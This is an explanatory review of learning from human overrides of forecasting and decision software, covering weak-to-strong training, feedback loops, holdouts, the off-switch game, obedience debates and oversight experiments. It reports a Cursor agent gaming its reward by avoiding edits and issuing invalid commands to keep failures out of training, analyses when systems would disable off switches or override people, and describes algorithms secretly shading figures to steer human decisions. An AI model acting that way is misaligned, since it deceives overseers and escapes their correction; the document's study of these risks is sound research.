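Random errors are easier to correct because they leave the right answer in the majority. Suppose managers label 500 products "keep" or "drop", and 100 of the labels are wrong. The labels are 80% accurate however the errors are distributed. If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels for each type of product are right, and a model that learns the most common label for each type can be right about all of them. If the 100 wrong labels are instead those of the only 100 imported products, a model that fits the labels well will be wrong about all of these products too.

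This example assumes that products of the same type have the same right answer. Burns and colleagues found a similar difference in an experiment with science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could imitate it exactly. The student hardly improved on it. In another, they flipped correct answers at random until the labels were as inaccurate as that supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than its labels.

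They then combined the two by adding random errors to the labels of the supervisor that the student could imitate. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as a formula does in judgmental bootstrapping.

To make imitation as easy as possible, the researchers also added the supervisor's answer to the text of each question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the reward for confidence, it fell from around 80% to about 5%.

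### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work explains more about when a student outperforms its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the experiment with openly available models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the student's gain depends on how well its knowledge complements the supervisor's, not only on how accurate the supervisor is. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches the compatible theoretical conclusion that a student can outperform its supervisor if its earlier training gave it features that suit the task better. In the paper's simulations, students whose features were poorly suited to the task never outperformed their supervisors.

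Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied a different kind of training, in which language models learn to reason from rewards, some of them wrong. In models that generalised, the training reward rose for a long time, and performance on new problems improved as it rose. Models whose reward peaked quickly had mostly memorised the training problems, so a developer could treat a very fast rise as a sign of possible memorisation. A small model that had failed with wrong rewards succeeded after the researchers first trained it on worked solutions and on more material from the subject.

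In a recent Anthropic paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. The best recovered 23% of the gap. They then had a team of AI agents search for better methods, which reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that they hadn't used in the search.

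Another of the agents' methods resembles the discount weights discussed earlier. It estimates how the supervisor's error rate depends on the features of a case, then combines each label with the strong model's own prediction. This method recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. When the researchers tried it on a much larger model with Anthropic's training system, it improved the result by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect they didn't find a good way to draw out the larger model's own predictions.

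These results show that a strong model with a weak supervisor can sometimes do almost as well as the same model trained on correct answers. But the agents searching for a method could score their predictions against the correct answers as often as they liked, which a company without outcome data can't do. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that earlier work has not closed the gap between models trained by weak supervisors and models trained on correct answers, and argues that developers should trust weak labels selectively.

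To do that, a developer has to know which labels to trust, and the labels may not contain this information. Suppose a manager raises her forecasts for products in red packaging. The model's inputs don't include packaging, so the model doesn't learn to do the same. It will be more accurate than the manager if red packaging makes no difference to sales, but may be less accurate if red packaging does sell better. Her overrides are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them which case applies.

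Li and Cai construct a pair of cases like this, with identical labels and models. In one, the model's squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. They prove that any method that uses only the labels to decide whether the training helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. The manager's company could find out by checking how a few of the red products sold.

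## What happens when managers and the model keep adapting to each other?

A correction fitted to past overrides relies on the manager continuing to make the same errors. But once a company retrains its model on her overrides, she sees different forecasts and may respond to them differently, and her responses go into the next round of training. This feedback loop can mislead a company even if each round of training looks sensible.

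### Anchoring on each model version

People tend to average the software's forecast with their own, so an override depends partly on which version of the software the manager saw. Suppose the shop manager privately expects to sell 140 units and always enters the midpoint between 140 and the forecast, and customers actually buy 124.

| Model | Recommendation (F) | Override (M) | Adjustment (A) | Perfect adjustment | Best weight |
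|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 120 | +20 | +24 | 1.2 |
| New | 120 | 130 | +10 | +4 | 0.4 |

Her opinion is the same in both rows, but she seems to adjust too little with the old model and too much with the new one. If the company applies the old weight of 1.2 to her new override, it will forecast 132, twice as far from actual sales as the new model's forecast of 120.

The company can run the new model on old months, but it can't find out what the manager would have entered if she had seen the new forecasts. It should therefore store the model version with every override, and go back to a cautious weight, such as one half, after a major change to the software.

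Planners may also change how strongly they react to the model's forecasts. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) summarises research from the University of Arkansas that combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. The retailer was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners made smaller adjustments as forecasts improved, but they reacted more strongly to poor forecasts when those came from AI. The researchers think people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

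In the laboratory, the "AI" label had no significant effect apart from this stronger reaction to poor forecasts. McKinley and colleagues report that planners at the retailer made larger adjustments to the AI system's forecasts overall. The retailer's two systems probably differed in more than their names, so the experiments are better evidence about the label's effect. The study doesn't measure anchoring, but it suggests that planners may treat a new system differently from the old one.

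### The exaggeration spiral

A manager may also respond to the correction. Suppose she always wants the final forecast to be 20 units above the software's, but sales always exceed the software's forecast by only 10 units. The company refits her discount weight after every round, using only the latest result.

1. She enters +20, and the company accepts it in full. Sales beat the software's forecast by 10, so the new weight is 10 / 20 = 0.5.
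2. Another +20 would now add only 10 units, so she enters +40 to get her 20. The new weight is 10 / 40 = 0.25.
3. She enters +80 and again gets 20. The new weight is 0.125.

Her entry doubles with each refit, so after ten refits she would have to enter +20,480. The final forecast is still 10 units too high, because she cancels every correction before it takes effect.

The spiral does more damage if several managers share a weight. A colleague who correctly enters +10 while the weight is 0.25 adds only 2.5 units to the forecast, so she has a reason to exaggerate too, even though she just wants it to be accurate.

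This invented case makes strong assumptions. The manager cares about the final figure and not about accuracy, she can see or guess the weight, nothing limits what she enters, and the gap between what she wants and what is right stays the same. If she wanted +12 instead of +20, her entries would grow by 20% a round instead of doubling.

Fitting the weight to all past rounds would slow the spiral but not stop it. Her entries would be about 20, 40, 67, 102 and 147. The large entries would dominate the calculation, so the weight would keep falling.

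Adding a constant to the regression would stop it. Sales were 10 units above the forecast whether she entered 20 or 40, so the best fit is a constant of 10 and a weight of zero. The forecast would then be right, but she would have no influence on it, even in a month when she knew something new.

A limit on entries works in a similar way. If the software accepts nothing above +80, the weight settles at 0.125 and her +80 adds the correct 10 units. But she now enters +80 every time, so the size of her adjustment no longer carries information. Removing her reason to exaggerate would be better, for example by letting her request safety stock separately and rewarding her for the accuracy of her forecast.

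### Recommendations that disappear

Managers can only override recommendations they see, so a model that learns to stop making a recommendation also stops getting evidence about it. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem.

They imagine a healthcare organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer few patients to heart specialists. The clinicians override referral recommendations, so the model learns to make fewer of them. Some patients who need a specialist then get worse, but their records show only the decline. Nothing connects it to a referral that the model didn't recommend.

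The usual checks would look reassuring because clinicians would override few recommendations, the model would predict their behaviour well, and its estimates of their skill would have stabilized. This warning from Singh and colleagues rests on reasoning, and they don't report a measured case.

A supervisor's own decisions can also keep her from learning whether a machine is right. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) analyse a person who supervises a machine in high-stakes tasks, such as deciding whether a patient needs a biopsy. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better than she is. She finds out whether the patient needed the biopsy, and so whether the machine's advice was right, only if she performs it.

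Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients need a biopsy. A better machine gives correct advice for 90% of both the patients who need one and those who don't, while a worse machine is correct for 70% of each group. If the doctor follows the better machine, she performs 45 necessary biopsies and 95 unnecessary ones. She never verifies the 855 cases in which it correctly advised against a biopsy.

Each necessary biopsy multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. Each unnecessary one multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. Her trust falls until she goes back to her own judgment. She then performs some biopsies that the machine advised against, finds that it was often right, and trusts it more. Once she follows it again, the unnecessary biopsies lower her trust again.

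De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this swinging never ends if cases that need action are rare enough. If they are common enough, most recommendations to act will turn out to be right even when the machine is worse than the supervisor, and she may become permanently convinced that it is better than she is. With the accuracy figures above, "rare enough" means up to about 33% of patients and "common enough" means more than about 65%. Between those levels, she eventually learns whether the machine is better or worse than she is.

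The result depends on the doctor drawing no conclusions from advice she couldn't check. A hospital that follows up untreated patients could avoid much of the problem. But the model shows how a supervisor can keep overriding a good machine without any built-in distrust of it. Training on overrides may also be harder as a result, because the same doctor could override the same machine often one year and seldom the next.

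### A code editor that retrains every two hours

The code editor Cursor has a completion model, Tab, that suggests what a programmer might do next, and the programmer can press a key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company released a new version to users, collected their acceptances and rejections, and trained the next version on them. Each cycle took only 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

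In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The actual reward also depended on the suggestion's size and other factors.

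The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers were apparently distracted less without losing many suggestions they wanted. These are the company's own figures. Acceptance measures whether a programmer wanted the code at that moment, not whether it worked.

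The short cycle lets Cursor collect fresh reactions to each version of its model instead of reusing old ones, which matters because its training method requires data from the version it is improving. Few companies could copy this. A monthly sales forecast, for example, produces only one outcome a month.

If Tab underestimates how often programmers would accept a certain kind of suggestion, it will stop showing that kind and get no acceptances or rejections to learn from. The training method partly protects against this because it lets the model vary its behaviour at random. But the less often Tab shows a kind of suggestion, the more slowly it can correct its estimate.

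A later Cursor system shows how a model can exploit the gaps in such feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding agent that Cursor could update as often as every five hours. Part of the agent's reward came from the edits it made to users' code. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Edits would have declined steeply if the company hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

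At another point, Cursor discarded training examples in which the agent issued an invalid command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A company that leaves awkward cases out of its override data could give the model or the managers a similar incentive.

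### Drift over generations

Small errors can accumulate when each model learns from people who have been using the previous one. Suppose a company trains every new model to copy the manager's overrides. She still expects 140 units and still enters the midpoint between that and the model's forecast. The first model forecasts 100 and she enters 120, so the second forecasts 120 and she enters 130. Later models forecast 130, 135 and 137.5. The forecasts approach 140, even if customers buy 124 units every month.

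Researchers who study how languages evolve use a similar idea, called iterated learning, in which each person learns from what the previous learner produced. Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, extend it to algorithms that choose what people see. In their model, the examples that people respond to come from two sources:

p(x | h) = (1 − ε) × p_seen(x | h) + ε × q(x)

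Here h is the algorithm's current estimate, p_seen is its own selection of examples, q is an unbiased sample, and ε is the share of unbiased examples. They find that over many rounds, the algorithm's estimates settle at a mixture of its starting assumptions and the bias caused by its own selection.

The extreme case is an algorithm that shows only the item it rates highest. People can teach it that this item is irrelevant, but not that a hidden item is relevant. Nasraoui and Shafto use the term "blind spot" for the items that people have little or no chance of seeing. People also add bias by choosing when to respond. For example, a disappointed customer may be more likely to leave a rating than a satisfied one.

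The analysis is preliminary theory and doesn't show how fast a real system drifts. In the shop example, sales data would stop the drift, because a model trained on sales of 124 wouldn't keep moving towards 140. The danger is greatest when the company can train only on people's reactions.

Outcomes don't always help, however, because people may have changed them by acting on the model's predictions. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of influenza. A high estimated risk leads many people to get vaccinated, so fewer fall ill. A model trained on the new data might then estimate a low risk, making vaccination seem unnecessary.

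Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk without treatment, and doctors treat them more intensively when the score is higher, lowering the risk by 0.8 points for each point of the score. The first model gives a score of 50%. The resulting risk is 50 − 0.8 × 50 = 10%, so the second model gives 10%. Doctors then treat these patients less, and the third model gives 42%. Later scores settle at about 28%.

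That score correctly predicts the risk that remains after the treatment it prompts, but it doesn't show the 50% risk that made treatment worthwhile. If doctors reacted slightly more strongly, lowering the risk by a full point for each point of score, the scores would alternate between 50% and 0% forever. Liley and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can lead to either pattern, under the simplifying assumption that each model perfectly predicts outcomes under the previous one.

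### Forecasts made before the recommendation appears

A company can measure how far managers move towards the software's recommendation by asking them for a forecast before they see it. If the company repeats the measurement with each new model, it can tell whether anchoring has changed.

Blind forecasts also remain useful when the model changes, because the manager made them without seeing any version's output. The company can run the new model on past months and work out how much weight her blind forecasts should have had beside it. Blind forecasts can also reveal exaggeration. If her overrides grow from +20 to +80 while her blind forecasts stay the same, she is probably responding to the discount and not to demand. This works only if she has no reason to exaggerate the blind forecasts as well, so the company shouldn't use them to set her stock.

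The main drawback is the time blind forecasts take. A planner who reviews 2,000 products a month and needs two minutes for each blind forecast would spend almost 67 hours on all of them, but about three hours on a random 5%. The software also has to hide its recommendation until she has finished. A planner who has used the same system for years may still have learned to forecast the way it does, so her blind forecast isn't completely independent.

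### Random holdouts

To test whether overrides still improve results, which blind forecasts don't show, a company can choose a random sample of cases and record the overrides there without applying them, as the car-parts retailer did in some of its stores. Repeating the test after each major update would show whether managers still improve on the new model.

When the company ignores a sample of overrides, it loses the benefit of the good ones. If overrides are worth 2 euros per product on average, ignoring them for 500 products costs 1,000 euros. The company can reduce the risk by excluding urgent cases, such as a product recall, but the result then applies only to the remaining cases. Managers may also take less care with their overrides if they know that the company ignores some of them.

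A different kind of holdout withholds the recommendation itself. It shows what people do and what happens without the model, so it gives the next model training data that the current one hasn't influenced. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large this group should be. A larger group makes the next model more accurate for everyone, but it also leaves more people without the current model's help.

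Their main example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best holdout would contain 10,271 pregnancies (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6% of the total. Doctors would treat these women as usual, without the score.

The paper's figures imply roughly 15 to 30 extra cases of pre-eclampsia in the holdout, compared with about 8,200 cases expected in the whole population. The estimate relies partly on synthetic data because the researchers couldn't access the records behind the original score. They argue that a holdout can still be the more ethical choice, since the alternatives spread the errors of an outdated or biased score across all patients.

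A hospital can't avoid the holdout by training on patients who received a score but no treatment, because doctors had a reason not to treat those patients and so they aren't a random sample. Smaller organisations need to hold out a larger share of their cases. If a model's squared error falls in proportion to the number of training cases, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. A population a hundred times smaller would need a holdout only ten times smaller, which in this example would be about a quarter of the smaller population's pregnancies.

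### A watch on recommendations no longer made

To detect lost evidence, a company has to monitor what its model has stopped recommending. It can keep running the previous version in the background and list the recommendations that only the old version makes. Singh and colleagues also suggest periodically testing recommendations that the model now rates as unpromising.

Running an old model usually takes little effort compared with having experts review the differences. Many recommendations will have disappeared for good reasons, so the company can use a list of missing recommendations only to decide which cases to review.

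Testing parts that the model no longer recommends costs more. Suppose a retailer stocks 120 of these parts a year, chosen at random, and 12 sell well. It can then estimate that about 10% of the dropped parts would sell well, with a standard error of just under 3 percentage points. If it loses 30 euros on each of the other 108 parts, the test costs 3,240 euros. If there are 10,000 dropped parts in the catalogue, the test would find only 12 of the roughly 1,000 good ones, but the retailer would know that the others exist and could retrain its model to find them.

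## Should a system obey an override it judges to be biased?

An override is both a command about the present case, such as an order to stock 150 units, and evidence a developer can use to train the model for future cases. Correcting for bias applies to its use as evidence. A company can stock the 150 units the shop manager asked for and still give her override a weight of one half in the next round of training.

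A manager's override can be a forecast or a command, and the two are easy to mix up. Suppose she enters 150 and the software changes it to 124 before the shop places its order. This does no harm if she meant 150 as a forecast and someone else decides how much to stock, but if the decision was hers, the software has overruled her. A system that picks whatever option it expects to turn out best will overrule her whenever it estimates that her bias does more harm than her knowledge does good, and it has more reason to do so the more it relies on its correction for her bias.

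### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a very simple form of this problem. A robot, which can stand for any automated system, is considering an action. It can act at once, without asking the human. It can announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for her but is uncertain what that is.

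Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

If the robot waits and she always chooses correctly, she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, it is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

Deferring to her is therefore better than acting alone as long as e is below 4.8 / 10.8, or about 0.44, so it is still better if she is wrong in four cases out of ten.

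Her margin for error shrinks as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Deferring is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 44% |
| 0.80 | 5.6 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 6% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and that it gains if it is unsure whether its planned action is good or bad. They contrast this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler would use an off switch badly, so giving the toddler one would be irresponsible.

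They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

Here, s measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises. The second term is the value that would be lost by deferring if she pressed the switch at random. Deferring is better only if the robot is uncertain enough, and her decisions depend enough on the action's value, to outweigh that loss.

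Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is imperfect, a robot must be uncertain to have a reason to leave its off switch working, though uncertainty alone is not enough. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a system may not value learning about people's preferences, or may doubt that it would learn the right ones.

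#### A wrong estimate of her errors

The robot acts on its estimate of the human's error rate, e, which may be wrong. Suppose she errs 10% of the time but the robot estimates 50%. It calculates that deferring is worth 0.6 and acting alone is worth 1.2, so it acts alone. At her true error rate, deferring is worth 4.92, so the robot loses 3.72 per case by overestimating how often she errs.

Such mistakes are likely in practice. Nobody sees what a blocked action would have achieved, so any estimate of the error rate depends partly on assumptions about the missing outcomes. The true rate can also differ between types of case. Merchants at the first car-parts retailer, for example, made useful overrides mainly for new products. A system that used one error rate for the whole range would ignore their overrides on new products.

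A systematic bias isn't enough to justify disobedience either. Suppose a cautious manager blocks every bad action but also half of the good ones. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.5 = 3, still more than the 1.2 from acting alone. She would have to block more than 80% of the good actions for the robot to do better by acting alone.

### When inferring her wishes beats obeying her

Obedience also has a drawback, because a robot that follows every order will follow the mistaken ones. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot a series of orders. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot can follow each order literally, or it can use all her orders so far to estimate what she wants and act on that estimate.

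The paper proves that the best possible robot that infers what a person wants from her orders, and acts on that, never does worse on average than an obedient robot. It does better unless she makes no mistakes. The gain comes from disobeying, since an obedient robot can't do better than the person giving the orders. The worse her orders are, the more the inferring robot eventually gains, although it also learns more slowly from poor orders.

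The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. An example shows what can happen if it doesn't. A buyer chooses between two suppliers every week, and the system records their prices and delivery times. Her choice fits a steady trade-off between price and delivery time in four weeks out of five.

| Reason for the exceptions | Obedient system is right in | System that follows the trade-off is right in |
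|---|---|---|
| She makes slips | 80% of weeks | 100% of weeks |
| She avoids a supplier that has been sending faulty goods | 100% of weeks | 80% of weeks |

If the data don't include quality, the log looks the same in both cases. It is again hard to tell bias from aims, but now the system acts on its guess against the manager's instructions.

Milli and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations where a robot chose among ten actions. When its model left out features that mattered to the human, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot, which they call "rebellion regret". When its model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it needed to but eventually reached the maximum gain. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

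That advice is harder to follow with a short record of overrides, because a model with many inputs can learn temporary patterns, as the fuller regression in the 2006 forecasting study did. A company may have to obey its managers until it has collected many more overrides and a model with enough inputs is reliable.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect when the robot's model is missing a feature. The robot obeys the first ten orders, even when its own estimate favours a different action. It then fits its model to each of these orders separately and checks whether the fitted model would choose the action that was ordered. A single order is usually easy to explain, so the model should nearly always pass. If it often fails, the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when no features were missing.

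The check wouldn't catch everything. If the buyer chose a supplier that was more expensive and slower, no sensible trade-off between price and speed could explain it, so the model would fail. But if she avoided faulty goods by choosing a more expensive supplier that happened to be faster, the model would attribute her choice to speed.

The simulated human also made random errors, whereas a biased manager errs in a consistent direction that a system can mistake for a preference. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people's preferences relate to their behaviour in a much more complex way than any of the standard models assume. They work out how far behaviour can depart from each model before the system draws wrong conclusions about what people want. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024)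 describes earlier experiments in which using a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred goals.

### When there is nothing left to learn

A system that defers in order to learn may stop deferring once it has learned enough. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

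In the worked example, deferring is worth 4.92 if she errs 10% of the time. Suppose the robot could instead keep control and study her past decisions, and that this reduced the payoff by 0.3 but led to a judgement that is wrong only 5% of the time. Keeping control would then be worth 6 − 10.8 × 0.05 − 0.3 = 5.16, which is better than deferring.

The article *updated deference* makes this a general objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. Once a system has learned all it can from people, it no longer gains by listening to them. A system that can foresee this also has a reason to avoid being shut down now, so that it can act on what it learns later.

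Ignoring overrides it judges to be biased would be harmless if the system ended up with the right goal, but it may not. Suppose a pricing system learns from overrides how managers trade revenue against leftover stock. The managers also keep some prices low to please regular customers, a goal the model can't represent. After several years, the model has a precise estimate of the trade-off and treats the remaining price cuts as mistakes. More overrides won't change this, because the model has no other way to explain those cuts.

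One possible repair is to make the system believe that watching people can't teach it any more about the right goal. But the system defers because it expects people to pursue that goal reasonably well, and if they do, their behaviour must reveal something about it. Another possible repair is to make the system believe that people's behaviour is good but ambiguous, because it serves several possible goals. The system could then probably find actions that serve all those goals even better than people do. If no evidence could resolve its uncertainty, the system would average over the remaining possible goals and behave as if it had a fixed one.

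*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a short debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation MIRI raised the objection, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of both robot papers. Russell replied that a system should never become certain of something false. It should start with a broad range of possible human goals and act cautiously or ask permission while it narrows them down. Even if its final goal were slightly wrong, people might get 99.9% of the value they wanted, which is probably more than they could achieve unaided. He also argued that if a system refuses to be switched off so that it can keep observing, this is a problem only if the observing might do harm, and in that case the system has a reason to ask first.

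Yudkowsky answered that a system can stop listening to people while it is still uncertain, as long as it expects that further evidence isn't worth collecting. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would lead to a goal far from what they want, and that even a perfect rule would produce a system that did the right thing but wouldn't let people correct it.

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a system could end up with a wrong model that no evidence can correct. For software that learns from overrides, this seems quite likely, because its inputs always leave out some of what managers know and care about. Russell's broad range of goals would help only if it included the missing ones. Such an error would do much less harm in a pricing tool than in the powerful AI that he and Yudkowsky had in mind, and an ordinary pricing tool doesn't plan ways to avoid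 being switched off. But its developers can produce a similar result by programming it to ignore managers whose discount weight is low.

### Recommendations shaded to offset a bias

A system can also control the final decision without rejecting any override. If it can predict how a manager will change its recommendation, it can show her a different figure, chosen so that her change produces the decision it had calculated. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, work out when this is possible.

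In one example, an algorithm estimates that a loan applicant has a 0.8 probability of repaying. The loan manager tends to underrate high probabilities and treats 0.8 as 0.67. He in effect takes the square root of the odds, so 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1. To make him act on odds of 4 to 1, the algorithm has to show him odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

The same method can offset a bias between groups. Suppose a female and a male defendant should both receive a score of 0.4, but the judge is more lenient towards women. The algorithm shows the judge 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man, and the judge arrives at 0.4 for both.

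The algorithm can learn such a bias from past decisions, even if all its earlier recommendations were truthful. Cases that looked the same to the judge but received different recommendations help, because they show how strongly the judge responds to the recommendation itself. Shading a recommendation fails if no recommendation would lead the judge to the decision the algorithm is aiming for.

#### What happens when the judge notices

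A judge who discovers the shading can reverse it. Suppose the true probability is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and the judge deliberately doubles the odds out of leniency. If both sides take turns adapting, the figures develop like this:

| Who adapts | Figure shown | What the judge does to the odds | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 50% | Doubles them | 67% |
| Algorithm | 33% | Doubles them | 50% |
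| Judge | 33% | Multiplies them by 4 | 67% |
| Algorithm | 20% | Multiplies them by 4 | 50% |
| Judge | 20% | Multiplies them by 8 | 67% |

After adapting ten times, the algorithm would show about 0.1% for a defendant whose true figure is 50%. This is the exaggeration spiral from the previous section with the roles reversed.

Xu and Dean show that if the algorithm and the judge anticipate each other from the start, the algorithm will reveal only a range that contains the true figure. The more their aims differ, the less it can usefully reveal. When their aims differ extremely, it gives the same recommendation in every case, so the judge learns nothing from it.

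#### For and against shading

The case for shading advice is that accurate advice often fails to produce good decisions. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* cites a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people performed best in only 16. If a loan manager misreads probabilities, adjusting the figure he sees to offset this may serve his own aims as well as the bank's, and he still decides about each applicant.

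The paper's own experiment shows that designing recommendations around people's responses can improve decisions. Participants made 25 simulated hiring decisions with different recommendation algorithms. The most helpful algorithm assumed that people follow advice selectively, when they are unsure themselves. People using it made better decisions than unassisted people and than the best algorithm acting alone. But choosing the most useful recommendations is different from stating a probability of 0.94 when the estimate is 0.8, and a company could openly explain the first practice to its managers.

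Managers may have private information, which is a strong argument against shading the algorithm's figures to offset their bias. Xu and Dean assume that the judge has no information the algorithm lacks, and they leave the other case to future work. Suppose the loan manager marks down applicants from one town because he has heard that its main factory is closing. An algorithm that treats this as bias will raise its figures for those applicants until his information no longer affects the decisions.

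Shading also makes it harder for people to judge the software. If applicants with a displayed repayment probability of 94% repay only 80% of the time, a manager who checks will conclude that the software is too optimistic and discount its estimates more. The managers' adjustments also become misleading training data unless the company stores both the software's estimate and the figure it displayed.

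Finally, the manager answers for decisions that the algorithm's designer has steered. Xu and Dean call this "accountability laundering". The bank could avoid it by showing him the true 0.8 and a note that he has usually treated such applicants as if the figure were 0.67. He could then correct the habit or explain what he knows. This may change fewer decisions than secretly adjusting the figure, but it leaves him able to disagree.

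### Overrides that bind at once

A company can keep command and evidence apart by making every override binding and deciding separately how much it should count in training:

1. The software carries out the override exactly as the manager entered it, even if her discount weight is low.
2. It stores its own recommendation, the override and her reason.
3. Once the outcomes are in, people other than the manager decide how much weight the override should have.
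4. The developer retrains the model with that weight.

The nearest precedent is Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on interruptible agents, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe. It treats an interruption as a forced change in the agent's actions. With limits on how often people interrupt, some learning methods can still find the best policy for the agent's given goal, so people can stop the agent without distorting what it learns. Managers' overrides are different because the company wants the model to learn from some of them, so someone has to decide how much each override counts in training.

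Binding overrides also protect against errors in the model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programmers' mistakes in specifying what a system should value can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey argues for systems whose obedience rests on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. A rule that says "carry out the override" can be such a module, because it works even if the estimate of the manager's bias is wrong. But he warns that simple ways of adding such guarantees to a system that learns people's values run into difficulties.

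Under this arrangement, the company has to accept the losses from biased overrides. It can limit them by deciding in advance who may override what, except where the law gives people the right to override. The car-parts retailer, for example, could have let merchants overrule the tool only for new products. That would still restrict the merchants, but people would have set the limit openly, rather than leaving software to judge each override as it came in.

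A greater weakness is that the next recommendation can undo the override. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a month and its manager wants 50 in reserve because the supplier has become unreliable. In March the software recommends ordering 100 units but accepts her override to 150. The shop sells 100 and has 50 left. In April the software follows the same rules, so it forecasts sales of 100, subtracts the 50 in stock and recommends ordering 50. If she approves this order without noticing that it uses up the reserve, the reserve will be gone by the end of the month.

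The company could let her enter the reserve as a standing instruction, such as "keep 50 extra until the end of June". The software could also flag any recommendation that would reverse a recent override. But a standing instruction can stay in force after the reason for it has passed, and many overrides are hard to express as a general rule.

A binding override also doesn't stop the software from skewing its later recommendations. If the developer trains the model to bring the manager's final orders close to the model's own target, the model can learn to recommend 30 units when its target is 50. Scoring the model on the accuracy of its displayed forecast instead would remove that incentive, but an undistorted forecast of 100 would still lead the software to recommend using up her reserve.

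## What makes human oversight of such a system effective?

Binding overrides protect people only if the overseer notices when the software is wrong. Experiments suggest that overseers often miss these errors, even when they know the software makes mistakes.

### How well people catch a model's errors

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how well people judge answers from an AI model that knows more than they do. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered three quarters of the questions correctly.

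In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, then questioned a chatbot about them and answered again.

| Who answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People after questioning the chatbot | 71% |
| Chatbot alone | 75% |

Participants would have done better by accepting the chatbot's original answers. They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the original answer was right, they raised the odds they gave it by a factor of about 4.5 on average, compared with about 2.2 when it was wrong. But that means they usually became more confident in wrong answers too.

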